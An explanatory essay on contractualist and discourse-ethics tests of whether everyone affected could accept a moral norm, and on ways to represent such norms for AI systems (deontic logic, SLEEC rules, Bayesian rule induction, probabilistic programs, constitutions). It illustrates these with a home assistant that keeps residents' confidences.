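# Representing moral norms in AI systems and testing whether everyone affected could accept them

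## What it means for a norm to be acceptable to everyone affected

Contractualism is a family of moral theories that derive right and wrong from what people could agree to. In discourse ethics, a related theory that the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed from the 1970s on, a norm is justified by free and equal argument among the people it affects. Under both, a moral rule must be one that everyone whose interests it affects could accept. Since about 2020, several researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend, or as they should) have proposed holding AI systems to that condition. Philosophers have interpreted "could" in at least four ways, and a rule can meet the condition under one interpretation but not another.

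For example, Ines, Marek and Ruth share a house and a home assistant, an AI system that talks with each of them, runs the appliances and remembers what it hears. Ines tells it about her health and her debts. Marek has a weak heart, so he is the resident most likely to need protecting. Ruth confides little and is seldom at risk. The assistant follows one norm: "do not pass on what a resident says in confidence, unless another resident is in serious danger".

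### Norms, preferences, values and verdicts

A norm is a general rule that requires, forbids or permits something, for certain agents and under certain conditions. The household norm forbids the assistant to repeat confidences, except in one kind of case. Ines's wish that Ruth should not hear about her debts is a preference. It ranks outcomes for one person and does not by itself bind anyone. Privacy and safety are values, which are things people think worth protecting, and neither settles what the assistant should do when they conflict. A verdict concerns a single case. If Ines admits to the assistant that she has been taking Marek's heart tablets, and the assistant warns him, "It was right to warn him" is a verdict. People who agree on that verdict may hold different norms.

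Developers often start from preferences because they are easy to collect. Annotators see two replies from a language model and pick the better one. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, show that such a choice reveals little about the principle behind it. In one record from a public dataset, a user types a nonsense sentence about a "flurk" in a "glooben", and both replies politely ask for clarification. The annotator chose the longer one and wrote that the shorter one sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. From the choice alone, a reader could have concluded that the annotator wanted more detail. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that annotators are mostly judging whether a reply counts as helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they want for themselves,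 so the question they answer already involves a norm.

Getting from a norm to a verdict is no easier. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely fix their own application, and cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of preference-labelling data. The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose version of contractualism is the best known, accepts much the same about moral principles, which he describes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) as often "just schemas". Such a principle specifies which considerations normally decide a kind of case, unless countervailing reasons of some specified kind are strong enough, and people must judge when they are. The phrase "serious danger" in the household norm also requires judgement, so all three residents could accept the norm and still disagree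 about whether missing tablets count.

### Four tests

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Applying this test to a principle means asking what reasons a person in each position under it would have to object. Only personal reasons count, meaning those that come from how living under the principle would affect that person's own life. Each objection is then weighed against other people's reasons for wanting the principle. Objectors must share the aim of finding principles that nobody else could reasonably reject, so they cannot reject a norm merely because another would suit them better.

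Scanlon's discussion of promises applies to the assistant almost without change. Someone in grave need could reasonably reject a principle that forbids ever breaking a promise in order to help him. But people could also reasonably reject a principle that allowed breaking a promise whenever doing so would help a third party more than keeping it would help the promisee, because assurances would then mean nothing. The principle that survives is that a promise binds unless breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need. The household norm is very nearly the same principle, applied to confidences instead of promises.

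These are objections to living under a rule, not only to the harm of any one act. Ines has reason to want her secrets kept, and also to want confidence that they will be. Scanlon calls this security, a term he takes from John Stuart Mill. He uses the idea to answer Derek Parfit, who thought the test far too demanding. Suppose Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and extend White's by many more. As Parfit reads the test, White could reasonably reject any principle that let Grey keep the organ. Scanlon replies that Parfit has considered only a single transaction. Under the rule White needs, White would have to give up the organ once someone else would gain more from it, and nobody could count on keeping their own organs.

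Habermas states his test in two principles. The first, (D), counts a norm as valid only if everyone affected approves it, or could approve it, as a participant in a practical discourse, an argument in which people try to convince one another by giving reasons. The second, (U), specifies what they have to approve. *On The Validity of Normative Life* (Epoché Magazine, 2023) quotes it as requiring that everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm is likely to have for everyone's interests, and that they prefer these to the consequences of the known alternatives. Habermas distinguishes a norm's validity from whether people follow it, so a household may obey a rule for years out of habit or fear without the rule being valid.

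John Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know neither their own place in society nor their own moral beliefs, so none of them can tilt a principle in their own favour. He designed the device for the basic institutions of a society. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks which principles people behind the veil would choose for AI. Each party tries to do well for themselves, but has to consider every position because they may turn out to occupy it. Which principles they choose depends heavily on how they handle that risk. Rawls had the parties protect the worst position. The economist John Harsanyi, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, had a risk-neutral chooser assign an equal probability to being each person, and that chooser picks the principles with the highest average utility.

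In David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), moral constraints are the terms that rational people, each pursuing their own aims, would agree on because each does better with them than without. These bargainers know exactly who they are. The outcome depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. Gauthier requires the starting position to be fair, and bargaining theory supplies formulas for dividing the gains. Scanlon objects that, on this approach, other people's reasons count for a person only if he happens to care about them or expects to feel the effects of what they do. He raises the same objection to Gerald Gaus's view, which he groups with Gauthier's, arguing that it lets a single citizen who thinks the needy are undeserving defeat a duty to help them.

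### One household, four answers

Suppose the residents must choose between the norm with its exception for serious danger and a stricter norm with no exception. The invented scores below rate how well each resident would fare, from 0 to 10. Ines can have her private conversations with another assistant on her own phone, so she does well enough without a household norm.

| | Ines | Marek | Ruth | Average | Lowest |
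|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Strict norm | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Norm with exception | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

Gauthier's bargain yields the strict norm because it makes all three people better off. Under the norm with the exception, Ines is no better off than she is with her phone, so she gains nothing by agreeing to it. Behind the veil, a chooser who guards against the worst position picks the norm with the exception, because its lowest score is 5, compared with 3 under the strict norm. Harsanyi's chooser picks the strict norm because its average score is higher.

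Scanlon's test also favours the exception, but for different reasons. Ines loses two points if the household adopts the exception and Marek loses two if it does not, so the amounts alone do not decide the matter. But Scanlon is inclined to agree with Parfit that a person's reason for wanting a benefit may depend on how badly off he will be without it, and Marek would be badly off. Ruth's one point does not strengthen Ines's objection, because the test considers each person's objection separately. The phone does not strengthen it either, because the leverage it gives Ines is not a reason for rejecting a principle.

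For Habermas, the table comes too early because the three people haven't yet discussed the norms together. If they did, Ines might point out that she would not have mentioned the tablets if she had feared exposure, in which case the exception would do little for Marek. Marek might propose that the assistant first press the speaker to own up, and break the confidence only if she refuses. Under (U), people compare a norm with the known alternatives, and discussion can add new ones.

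A developer who says that everyone could accept a norm tells the residents very little unless they also know which test the developer used and which other norms it considered.

### Actual, predicted and idealised acceptance

"Accept", like "could", is ambiguous. Actual acceptance is agreement people have given when asked, as when all three residents tap "agree" while installing the assistant. Predicted acceptance is a forecast of what particular people would say if asked, such as a model's estimate, based on Ines's past messages, that she would very probably tap "agree". Idealised acceptance is agreement people would give under specified better conditions, such as full information, equal standing or reasonableness. Ines accepts in this sense if she would agree once she knew all the facts and was willing to give due weight to the others' interests, even if she is refusing now.

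Substituting one of these for another requires an argument. Ruth may have tapped "agree" because the other two threatened to move out and leave her with the rent. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people with few opportunities and little hope adapt by wanting less, so what they settle for is poor evidence of what they deserve. Even an accurate forecast of acceptance reproduces these defects. Idealised acceptance avoids them, but no poll can confirm it, since the people who answer are not in the specified conditions, and whoever specifies those conditions strongly influences the result. Full information, for instance, is not enough, because, as Gabriel observes, a well-informed and instrumentally rational person can still want to harm others.

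Rawls, Gauthier and Scanlon all work with idealised acceptance. But in 2025 Scanlon wrote that he somewhat regretted the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, when in his view it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. If he is right, a unanimous vote in the household is at most evidence that the norm is sound, and an accurate forecast of that vote is less direct evidence still.

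Habermas wants the people affected to argue with each other. He asks for "qualified assent", which must be won by reasons alone, so Ruth's frightened tap does not count. He calls this reliance on reasons communicative action, and he calls moving someone by threat or reward strategic action. The assent must also come from the participants themselves. (U), in a phrase Epoché Magazine quotes, "regulates only argumentation among an actual plurality of participants". A single thinker who imagines every position does not meet that requirement, however fair-minded he is. Rawls's chooser can reason alone in this way, because nothing distinguishes the parties behind the veil. One reason for requiring real dialogue is that people misread each other's interests, and the person whose interests they are is well placed to point out the mistake, as Ines was about the tablets.

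The demand is hard to meet. An article in Epoché Magazine allows that the argument may be extremely rushed when the situation is urgent, but an assistant that must decide tonight whether to warn Marek cannot convene the household, and a small child or a future lodger could not take part anyway. Separately, Scanlon thinks that theories of interpersonal deliberation such as Habermas's go no deeper than his own, because they too ultimately rest on claims about which reasons are good.

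Even good conditions may not produce agreement. *Societal and technological progress*, which argues that alignment researchers should manage conflict instead of seeking moral unity, uses the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that rational agents talking under ideal conditions would eventually arrive at a single ethics, and it treats the axiom as optional and doubtful. Scanlon leaves some room for this doubt, since he allows that facts about reasons may not be fully determinate and that some moral questions may therefore have no answer. He also thinks that some norms are partly conventional. People need privacy, but different households can draw its boundaries differently, and once a reasonable and fair practice is in place, it is wrong to break it. More than one confidentiality norm might therefore pass the test, and the residents would still have to pick one.

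### The charge of redundancy

Critics have long suspected that the idea of rejection is redundant in Scanlon's theory. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth about Ines's debts for no good reason. On Scanlon's account, this is wrong because Ines could reasonably reject a principle that permitted it, and her reasons for rejecting it would be the broken confidence and the humiliation. Critics object that these already made the act wrong, so appealing to rejection adds nothing to the explanation. A related charge is circularity. If Ines's ground for rejecting the principle is that disclosure violates her right to privacy, the theory uses one moral claim to explain another.

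Scanlon's 2025 paper addresses the charge of circularity. He argues that calling a rejection reasonable means that the person has sufficient reason for it, given a certain range of considerations. This is no more a moral claim than calling someone unreasonable for refusing to believe clear evidence. The test gets its content from the range of reasons it admits, which are personal reasons. Rights are not among them, so a right to one's organs cannot be used to explain why nobody could reasonably reject a principle letting people keep theirs. Scanlon grants that the test is moral in one respect, since it treats similar reasons of different people as equally important, but he does not think this undermines the explanation.

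The same points answer the objection that the test is redundant. Ines's humiliation cannot by itself make disclosure wrong, because she might be just as humiliated when the assistant tells Marek about the tablets, and in that case the assistant does right. The cases differ in how her reason compares with other people's reasons, and the test exists to make that comparison. Some of the relevant reasons, such as everyone's interest in being able to confide at all, are not features of the single act. Scanlon also uses the theory to explain why anyone should treat moral conclusions as authoritative, which calling an act a breach of confidence does not do. His answer is that living with others on terms one can justify to each of them is an appealing way to live.

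This seems a good reply when people's interests conflict. It is less convincing for plain cruelty, where nobody can offer a reason in its defence and the victim's suffering seems enough to explain why it is wrong. Scanlon also concedes that judgements about the sufficiency of reasons are complicated, and that this makes his theory less clear and perhaps less explanatory. This is a practical problem for anyone building a system, because the test gives a machine a list of reasons to compare but not their weights, which have to come from somewhere else.

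### Why AI researchers took up the idea

Gabriel arrives at fair agreement as the basis for choosing principles by ruling out alternatives. He considers aligning an AI system with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. Instructions can have unintended results when a system takes them literally. Intentions and preferences, even informed ones, can be malicious. Appealing to interests doesn't settle how to weigh one person's good against another's. That leaves principles founded on values, which raises the question of whose values to use. Gabriel does not think discovering the true moral theory would settle this question, because its discoverer could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, and building the theory into powerful systems would impose it on people who disagreed.

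Gabriel therefore asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles while the disagreement lasts, and offers three candidates. People might look for an overlapping consensus, in which they endorse the same principles for different reasons, as many already do with human rights. They might choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, where he expects them to want safety, some human control and perhaps a guarantee for the worst-off. Or they might combine their views by voting and other methods of social choice. He also notes that a contractualist agent must understand what a reason is, which most systems could not do in 2020. This is much less of an obstacle now, because language models can produce objections to a rule and weigh them in ordinary prose.

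Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop a contractualist proposal that Zhi-Xuan had put forward in 2022, and they set it against a rival, the maximisation of everyone's aggregate preferences. The rival has a theorem behind it. Harsanyi showed that if each person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum:

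U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is the utility of outcome x to person i, and the weights w are fixed numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that there may be no common scale for comparing people's utilities, that computing the best outcome for humanity is intractable, and that no developer who could realistically build an impartially benevolent planner has the incentive to do so. They propose that the people with a stake in each kind of system negotiate norms for its role. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and home assistants would follow norms for home assistants.

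Their case is mainly practical. Self-interested parties have a reason to take part because each stands to gain. A system has to learn only a limited set of constraints, not everyone's preferences. People who could not negotiate over the details of how a model is trained can still argue about a rule. They also make a moral argument, that parties who will never share a single scale for ranking all outcomes may still agree on particular norms. In one of their examples, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and a simple tally would then favour the copying. A contractualist procedure could instead give the copyright holders a veto, because they can reasonably reject the majority's preference.

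Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not settle which of the philosophers' tests should govern the negotiation. They write that Gauthier's test, mutual benefit from a fair starting point, may be enough, but they lean towards norms that developers can justify to each stakeholder on grounds none can reasonably reject. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin lean a similar way. They comment on resource-rational contractualism, a proposal to approximate ideal agreement with less demanding methods, and suggest a modified version that centres on impartial deliberation.

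If the parties never agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to. This replaces actual acceptance with predicted or idealised acceptance, and has the weaknesses of whichever is used. They add that each party can run its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous where one party's system substantially harms others, and hope that political negotiation will help in those cases. They also expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a scale for ranking all consequences, which is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it.

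In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling consider what developers owe the people their systems affect. They argue that two familiar targets, alignment with human intentions and the formula that a system should be helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete because they give too little guidance to a system that deals with several parties. When Marek asks the assistant what Ines said about him last night, for example, helping him conflicts with not harming her. They also argue that both targets have the wrong kind of justification, since neither accounts for the need to justify what a system does to the people it affects, who may hold different beliefs about value. Gabriel and Keeling would instead align systems with principles produced by a fair process, and they describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

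On this view, a developer must do more than write down good principles. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov of the research group MINT examine crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles. They conclude that where reasonable people disagree about a moral question, none of the three gives a model's controversial answers adequate evidence or political legitimacy. A manufacturer could put the household norm into such a constitution and train the assistant to follow it perfectly without showing that Ines, Marek and Ruth could accept it.

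## Writing a norm in a form a machine can use

A manufacturer could store the household norm as a written constitution. Engineers also write norms as formulas in a logic of obligation, as rules with listed exceptions, and as hypotheses with probabilities attached. The form determines what a computer can check and affects how much Ines, Marek and Ruth can find out about the norm before they say whether they accept it.

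### Obligation and permission

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Its best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic, adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic, where Op means "it is obligatory that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) uses this operator to define the other notions. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p), and forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (O¬p). Logicians interpret these formulas by counting some of the ways the world could be as acceptable. Then p is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, and permitted if it holds in at least one. They also assume that at least one world is acceptable, which rules out conflicting obligations.

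Let d stand for "the assistant passes on what Ines said" and s for "another resident is in serious danger". The household norm becomes:

¬s → O¬d

The formula covers only the case where nobody is in danger. When somebody is in danger, the residents still have to choose between Pd, which allows the assistant to speak, and Od, which requires it to, and that choice matters to Marek.

Once a norm is written as a formula, a computer can derive what follows from it and test it for contradictions. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues count this as a clear advantage of symbolic formats, because engineers can in principle prove that a system's moral reasoning works as intended. They add that the leading logics can express several competing moral theories, including some that do not judge acts by their consequences alone.

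### Duties that arise from a breach

Suppose the residents add a second norm: "if you have passed it on, tell the resident". Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has broken another duty. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties cause trouble for the standard logic. Let t stand for "the assistant tells Ines that it has passed on her secret". Nobody is in danger, and the assistant gossips about her debts anyway. Four statements then seem true:

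1. The assistant ought not to pass the secret on: O¬d
2. It ought to be that, if the assistant does not pass it on, it does not tell Ines that it has: O(¬d → ¬t)
3. If the assistant passes it on, it ought to tell Ines: d → Ot
4. The assistant passes it on: d

In English, these statements are consistent, and none follows from the others. In the logic, statements 1 and 2 imply O¬t, while 3 and 4 imply Ot, so the assistant both ought to tell Ines and ought not to tell her, which is a contradiction in this system.

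Rewriting the formulas does not help. If the third becomes O(d → t), it is no longer independent, because it follows from the first alone. The assistant keeps the secret in every acceptable world, so any statement that begins "if it passes the secret on" is automatically true in all of them. O(d → ¬t), which would require the assistant to hide the breach, follows in the same way. If the second statement becomes ¬d → O¬t, it follows from the fourth for a similar reason.

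Allowing conflicting obligations does not help either. In the usual systems, a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. The formulas also imply O(¬d ∧ t), so the assistant ought to both keep the secret and tell Ines that it has not kept it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through the same puzzle using a broken promise and an apology.

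One common repair treats conditional obligation as a basic notion. O(t | d) means that t is obligatory given d, and it is true when t holds in all the best worlds where d holds. The best worlds overall contain no gossip, but among worlds with gossip, the best are those where the assistant admits it, so the contradiction disappears. It is still hard to say when the assistant should act on the conditional duty. If the assistant should act on it whenever the condition is true, the results can be absurd. Forrester (1984) considers the principle that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If Doe is going to kill her, it would follow that he ought to kill her gently, although he could still refrain. But the truth of the condition must sometimes be enough, or the conditional duty would never guide anyone's actions.

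Under a compromise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the duty applies only once the condition holds and nobody can change that. This works well for the assistant, because once Ruth has heard about the debts, nobody can undo it, and the assistant ought to tell Ines.

Standard Deontic Logic also leaves out who has the duty, as in "It is obligatory that Ruth does not learn of the debts." Logicians can add an operator for what a particular agent brings about. This distinguishes a norm that forbids the assistant to tell Ruth from one that requires it to make sure she never finds out, perhaps by hiding letters from the bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction between not lighting a candle and locking it away so that nobody else can light it.

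The standard system also classifies everything as obligatory, forbidden or optional, so it cannot record that a household has never decided something, such as whether the assistant may keep recordings. An extra operator meaning "according to these rules" solves this. Anyone testing acceptability needs that operator, because the residents may have discussed and accepted a permission but have had no chance to object to something nobody raised.

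### Rules with exceptions and priorities

Engineers who work on care robots often use a simpler format called SLEEC, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule has a trigger, a response and a chain of exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions and do not set its overall goals.

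Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate a nursing-home example into ordinary logic. A robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Most of the work lies in interpreting "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will miss it if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add that she may then join remotely, without contradicting himself, so the suggestion is not part of the sentence's meaning. Troquard and colleagues therefore read "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ". The words "in which case" supply the other half:

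φ unless ψ in which case χ = (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

The household norm has no "in which case", which is why its formula left emergencies open. A version that fills the gap, in the notation that Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe, might run:

```
R1  when ConfidenceHeard then KeepConfidence
      unless seriousDanger then WarnResidentAtRisk within 10 minutes
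      unless speakerOwnsUp then KeepConfidence

R2  when ConfidencePassedOn then TellSpeaker within 1 hour
```

When several exceptions apply, the outermost one takes priority. Here that is the last exception, which adopts Marek's proposal that the speaker should first have a chance to own up. If the two exceptions were swapped, the assistant would warn Marek even after Ines had told him herself. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of rule, uses if–then–else instead of "unless" because a chain of exceptions has more than one logical reading.

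R2 is the duty that caused the contradiction in deontic logic. It causes none here, because it has no effect until a confidence has got out. Input/output logic, a more recent branch of deontic logic, works in a similar way. It stores norms as pairs of a condition and a consequence, and computes which obligations apply given the facts. A drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that statements about obligations, such as "Ruth believes the assistant ought to tell", become hard to express.

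Software can then look for faults in a set of rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call for help when it finds the user on the floor, but forbids the call for a few minutes if the user does not consent. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then sounds, the robot cannot obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, so that the robot can wait for it to end and still call in time.

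Such tools detect conflicts between rules and three other faults. A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always satisfies it. A set of rules is insufficient if it fails to prevent something people want to prevent, and too restrictive if the system cannot do its job while following it. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that lets people from different professions write rules and check them for all four faults. The tool builds on methods that earlier case studies applied to care robots, drones that look for diseased trees, and manufacturing robots.

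A tool can find the conflict between the fall and the fire, but it cannot decide who should give way. The shorter ban takes time away from a person who has refused help, and that person might object. Calinescu and colleagues want stakeholders to take part in such repairs. Stakeholders also begin the process by naming principles such as autonomy, choosing a measurable proxy for each, and linking it to something the robot can detect. The proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot obtains through speech recognition. But a robot that only listens for "yes" would count Ruth's frightened agreement as consent.

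Other formats rank rules explicitly instead of relying on the order of exceptions. Fisher and colleagues mention John Horty's use of default logic, in which a rule supports a conclusion unless other considerations defeat it. Structured argumentation also stores the arguments for and against a conclusion. With any of these formats, someone still has to define "serious danger". In R1 this condition is either true or false, so a resident who reads the rule cannot tell how alarming the evidence must be before the assistant speaks.

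### Inferring a norm from behaviour

If a household has never written down its norms, a newly installed assistant might try to infer them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes simulated agents that do this. The agents assume that everyone follows a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If others repeatedly pass up something they would like, a norm may explain it.

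The format is a small grammar. A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a result that those actions must not bring about. An obligation consists of a condition, a result and a deadline, such as "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps". A program can generate many candidate norms by combining parts and changing thresholds. The household prohibition would cover acts of telling, and its forbidden result would be that someone learns a confidence when nobody is in serious danger. In the rule about owning up, the condition would be that a confidence has got out, the result would be that the speaker knows this, and the deadline would be an hour.

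The agent attaches a probability to each candidate and revises it with Bayes' rule:

new belief in the norm ∝ probability of the observed action if the norm holds × old belief

For example, suppose a new assistant gives a probability of 0.1 to the strict norm "never pass on a confidence". It watches Ruth, who often hears things the others would like to know. If the norm holds, the assistant expects her to keep quiet 90% of the time. If it doesn't, she would keep quiet only 30% of the time. After she keeps quiet once, the probability becomes

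(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

Further silences raise the probability to 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96. Then Ruth repeats something, which had a 10% chance of happening under the norm and a 70% chance without it, so the probability falls to 0.79.

But suppose Ruth told Marek that his tablets were missing. The version of the norm with an exception for serious danger does not apply to that case, so she was equally likely to speak whether or not that version held. If the assistant had started from the same probability for this version, that probability would still be 0.96. The assistant would then give high probabilities to both versions, although only one describes how the household behaves.

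Oldenburg and Tan's agents make the same mistake, because they update each candidate separately, as if it were the only norm. An exact calculation would have to compare every possible combination of the 68 candidates in the experiments, or about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. To estimate how likely an action is under a norm, an agent plans what it would do if it followed that norm and treats actions with higher planned value as more probable.

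In the simulated world, agents gather apples, clean a river and pay one another for cleaning. In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. On average, it learned 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. It believed in about 13 norms, of which about four were correct. Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so no agent ever moved about while it was more than 55% dirty, and learners concluded that moving was forbidden at those times. The method was much faster than earlier trial-and-error methods, which needed millions of steps, but a household assistant that learned nine extra norms for every four correct ones would be impractical.

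The learner also missed a real duty. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they often failed because they had to chase the cleaners to do it. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this duty was only 0.4. It had mistaken a norm that was hard to keep for one that did not exist. This is bad for the cleaners, because their claim to payment is left out of the learned norms.

As new agents replaced those that died, prohibitions survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, but the group forgot all its original obligations even with lifespans of 600. Groups that started with no norms converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Tan call these "silly" norms and think they probably persisted because the agents were built to dislike breaking any norm they believed in.

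This method can save people from writing down every norm, and it shows how sure the system is about each one. But it learns which norms people comply with. If Ruth keeps quiet because she is afraid of the others, the assistant records the same silences and reaches the same 0.96.

### Agreements as probabilistic programs

Kartik Chandra and Max Kleiman-Weiner took the idea of a grammar further in 2026. Like Gabriel and Franklin, they were commenting on resource-rational contractualism, and they asked in what form a mind could store an agreement. They proposed a "legalese-of-thought", a language whose clauses people can recombine into new agreements. A program is a natural candidate because it can be built from simple parts and then run.

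Programmers have tried this with smart contracts, which express an agreement in code that a computer carries out automatically. The code is unambiguous and always produces the same result from the same inputs, but for the same reason it cannot adapt when something happens that nobody foresaw. Such cases have cost people millions of dollars. Ordinary contracts, by contrast, rarely try to cover everything. Negotiators put vague terms into treaties so that they can agree now and argue about the details later. The US Constitution prohibits "unreasonable" searches without defining the word.

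Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner propose writing norms as probabilistic programs, which combine explicit rules with estimates of how likely things are. A clause could permit an act if the agent is confident the other person wants it. Such a program can represent uncertainty about the present facts, what will happen, and what the agreement means.

In the household, the assistant might put the chance that Ines really took the tablets at 0.6, since she could have been joking, and the chance that the residents would count missing tablets as serious danger at 0.5. If the two are independent, the chance that the exception applies is 0.3. Under rule R1, the assistant would have to reduce this to yes or no. The probabilistic version keeps the two uncertainties separate, so the assistant can see that asking Ines would help with the first and asking the whole household would help with the second.

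Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner propose this but report no experiment to support it. It seems to suit any norm containing a word like "serious" better than a smart contract does. But the assistant still needs a threshold for speaking. With a threshold of 0.25 it warns Marek tonight, but with 0.5 it does not. Marek will want a low threshold and Ines a high one, so the threshold is part of the norm they have to accept. Vague wording, as in the treaties, makes agreement easier partly because it postpones such disputes.

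### Principles in plain language

Model constitutions keep the vague words and leave the language model to interpret them. Residents can read these documents, and a principle in ordinary language can cover cases that no programmer listed. But a constitution does not usually determine which principle takes priority when two conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes an account by the AI company Anthropic of its training method, in which the model drew one principle each time it criticised and revised a reply. Over many rounds the model used each principle often, but it never had to weigh the whole list at once.

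Buyl and colleagues measured how often a list of principles settles which of two replies is better. They used two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of replies for safety, and 21 principles from a project that gathered suggestions from the public. For every pair, the language model GPT-4o took each principle separately and judged either that one reply fitted it better or that neither did. A pair counts as consensus if at least one principle favours one reply and none favours the other, as conflict if principles favour different replies, and as indifference if no principle favours either. Conflicts occurred in 15–20% of pairs, and indifference left more pairs unsettled.

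Even when there was a consensus, human annotators sometimes chose against it, 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset. In the other dataset, from Peking University, they did so 14.4% of the time when judging overall quality and 20.0% when judging helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators were not working from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely left them to use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. The "consensus" is also GPT-4o's reading of the principles, and GPT-4o almost never disagreed with it. The figures show that the annotators and GPT-4o often disagreed about the same replies, but not which of them misapplied the principles.

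When principles conflicted, annotators of Anthropic's dataset most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, though no principle always won. Training then changed this order. Two reward models, which learn to predict human choices, ranked 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. For two language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%. So even if the residents had approved the annotators' priorities, the assistant in their house might follow different ones.

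Razeghi points out that interpretation also shows up in behaviour that such datasets do not measure. A model given an unclear request may ask a question, answer tentatively, refuse, or offer something more limited. A test that compares two finished replies to find the better one cannot measure how often the model would have asked first. This matters a great deal in the household, because Marek's proposal depends on the assistant speaking to Ines before it does anything else. Razeghi recommends that systems, or the people who train them, record why one principle overrode another, much as judges give reasons, so that outsiders can review the decision.

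### What the record must contain

A resident who wants to know whether she could accept a norm needs four pieces of information. None of these formats requires a developer to supply all of them. For the household norm, they might be:

| | Household norm |
|---|---|
| Scope | Binds the home assistant; covers what any resident tells it in confidence, but not what guests say |
| Conditions | Keep the confidence; if someone is probably in serious danger, press the speaker to own up, then warn the person at risk if she refuses; report any disclosure to the speaker |
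| Burden | The speaker may face exposure; the person in danger bears the risk during the delay |
| Reason | People need to be able to confide; the exception is there to prevent serious harm |

Scope matters because Habermas's test concerns the effects of everyone observing the norm. Those effects would change if the norm also bound the assistant on Ines's phone, since she could no longer confide in it instead. The conditions have to include the threshold for "probably" and how much time the speaker gets, because Ines and Marek would object to different values of each.

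Formal methods leave out the burden more often than any other item. Agency operators in deontic logic identify who has the duty, and a SLEEC rule specifies what the robot must do. But the assistant loses nothing whether it speaks or keeps quiet. The residents bear the burden, and Scanlon's test compares the objections of the people who would bear it.

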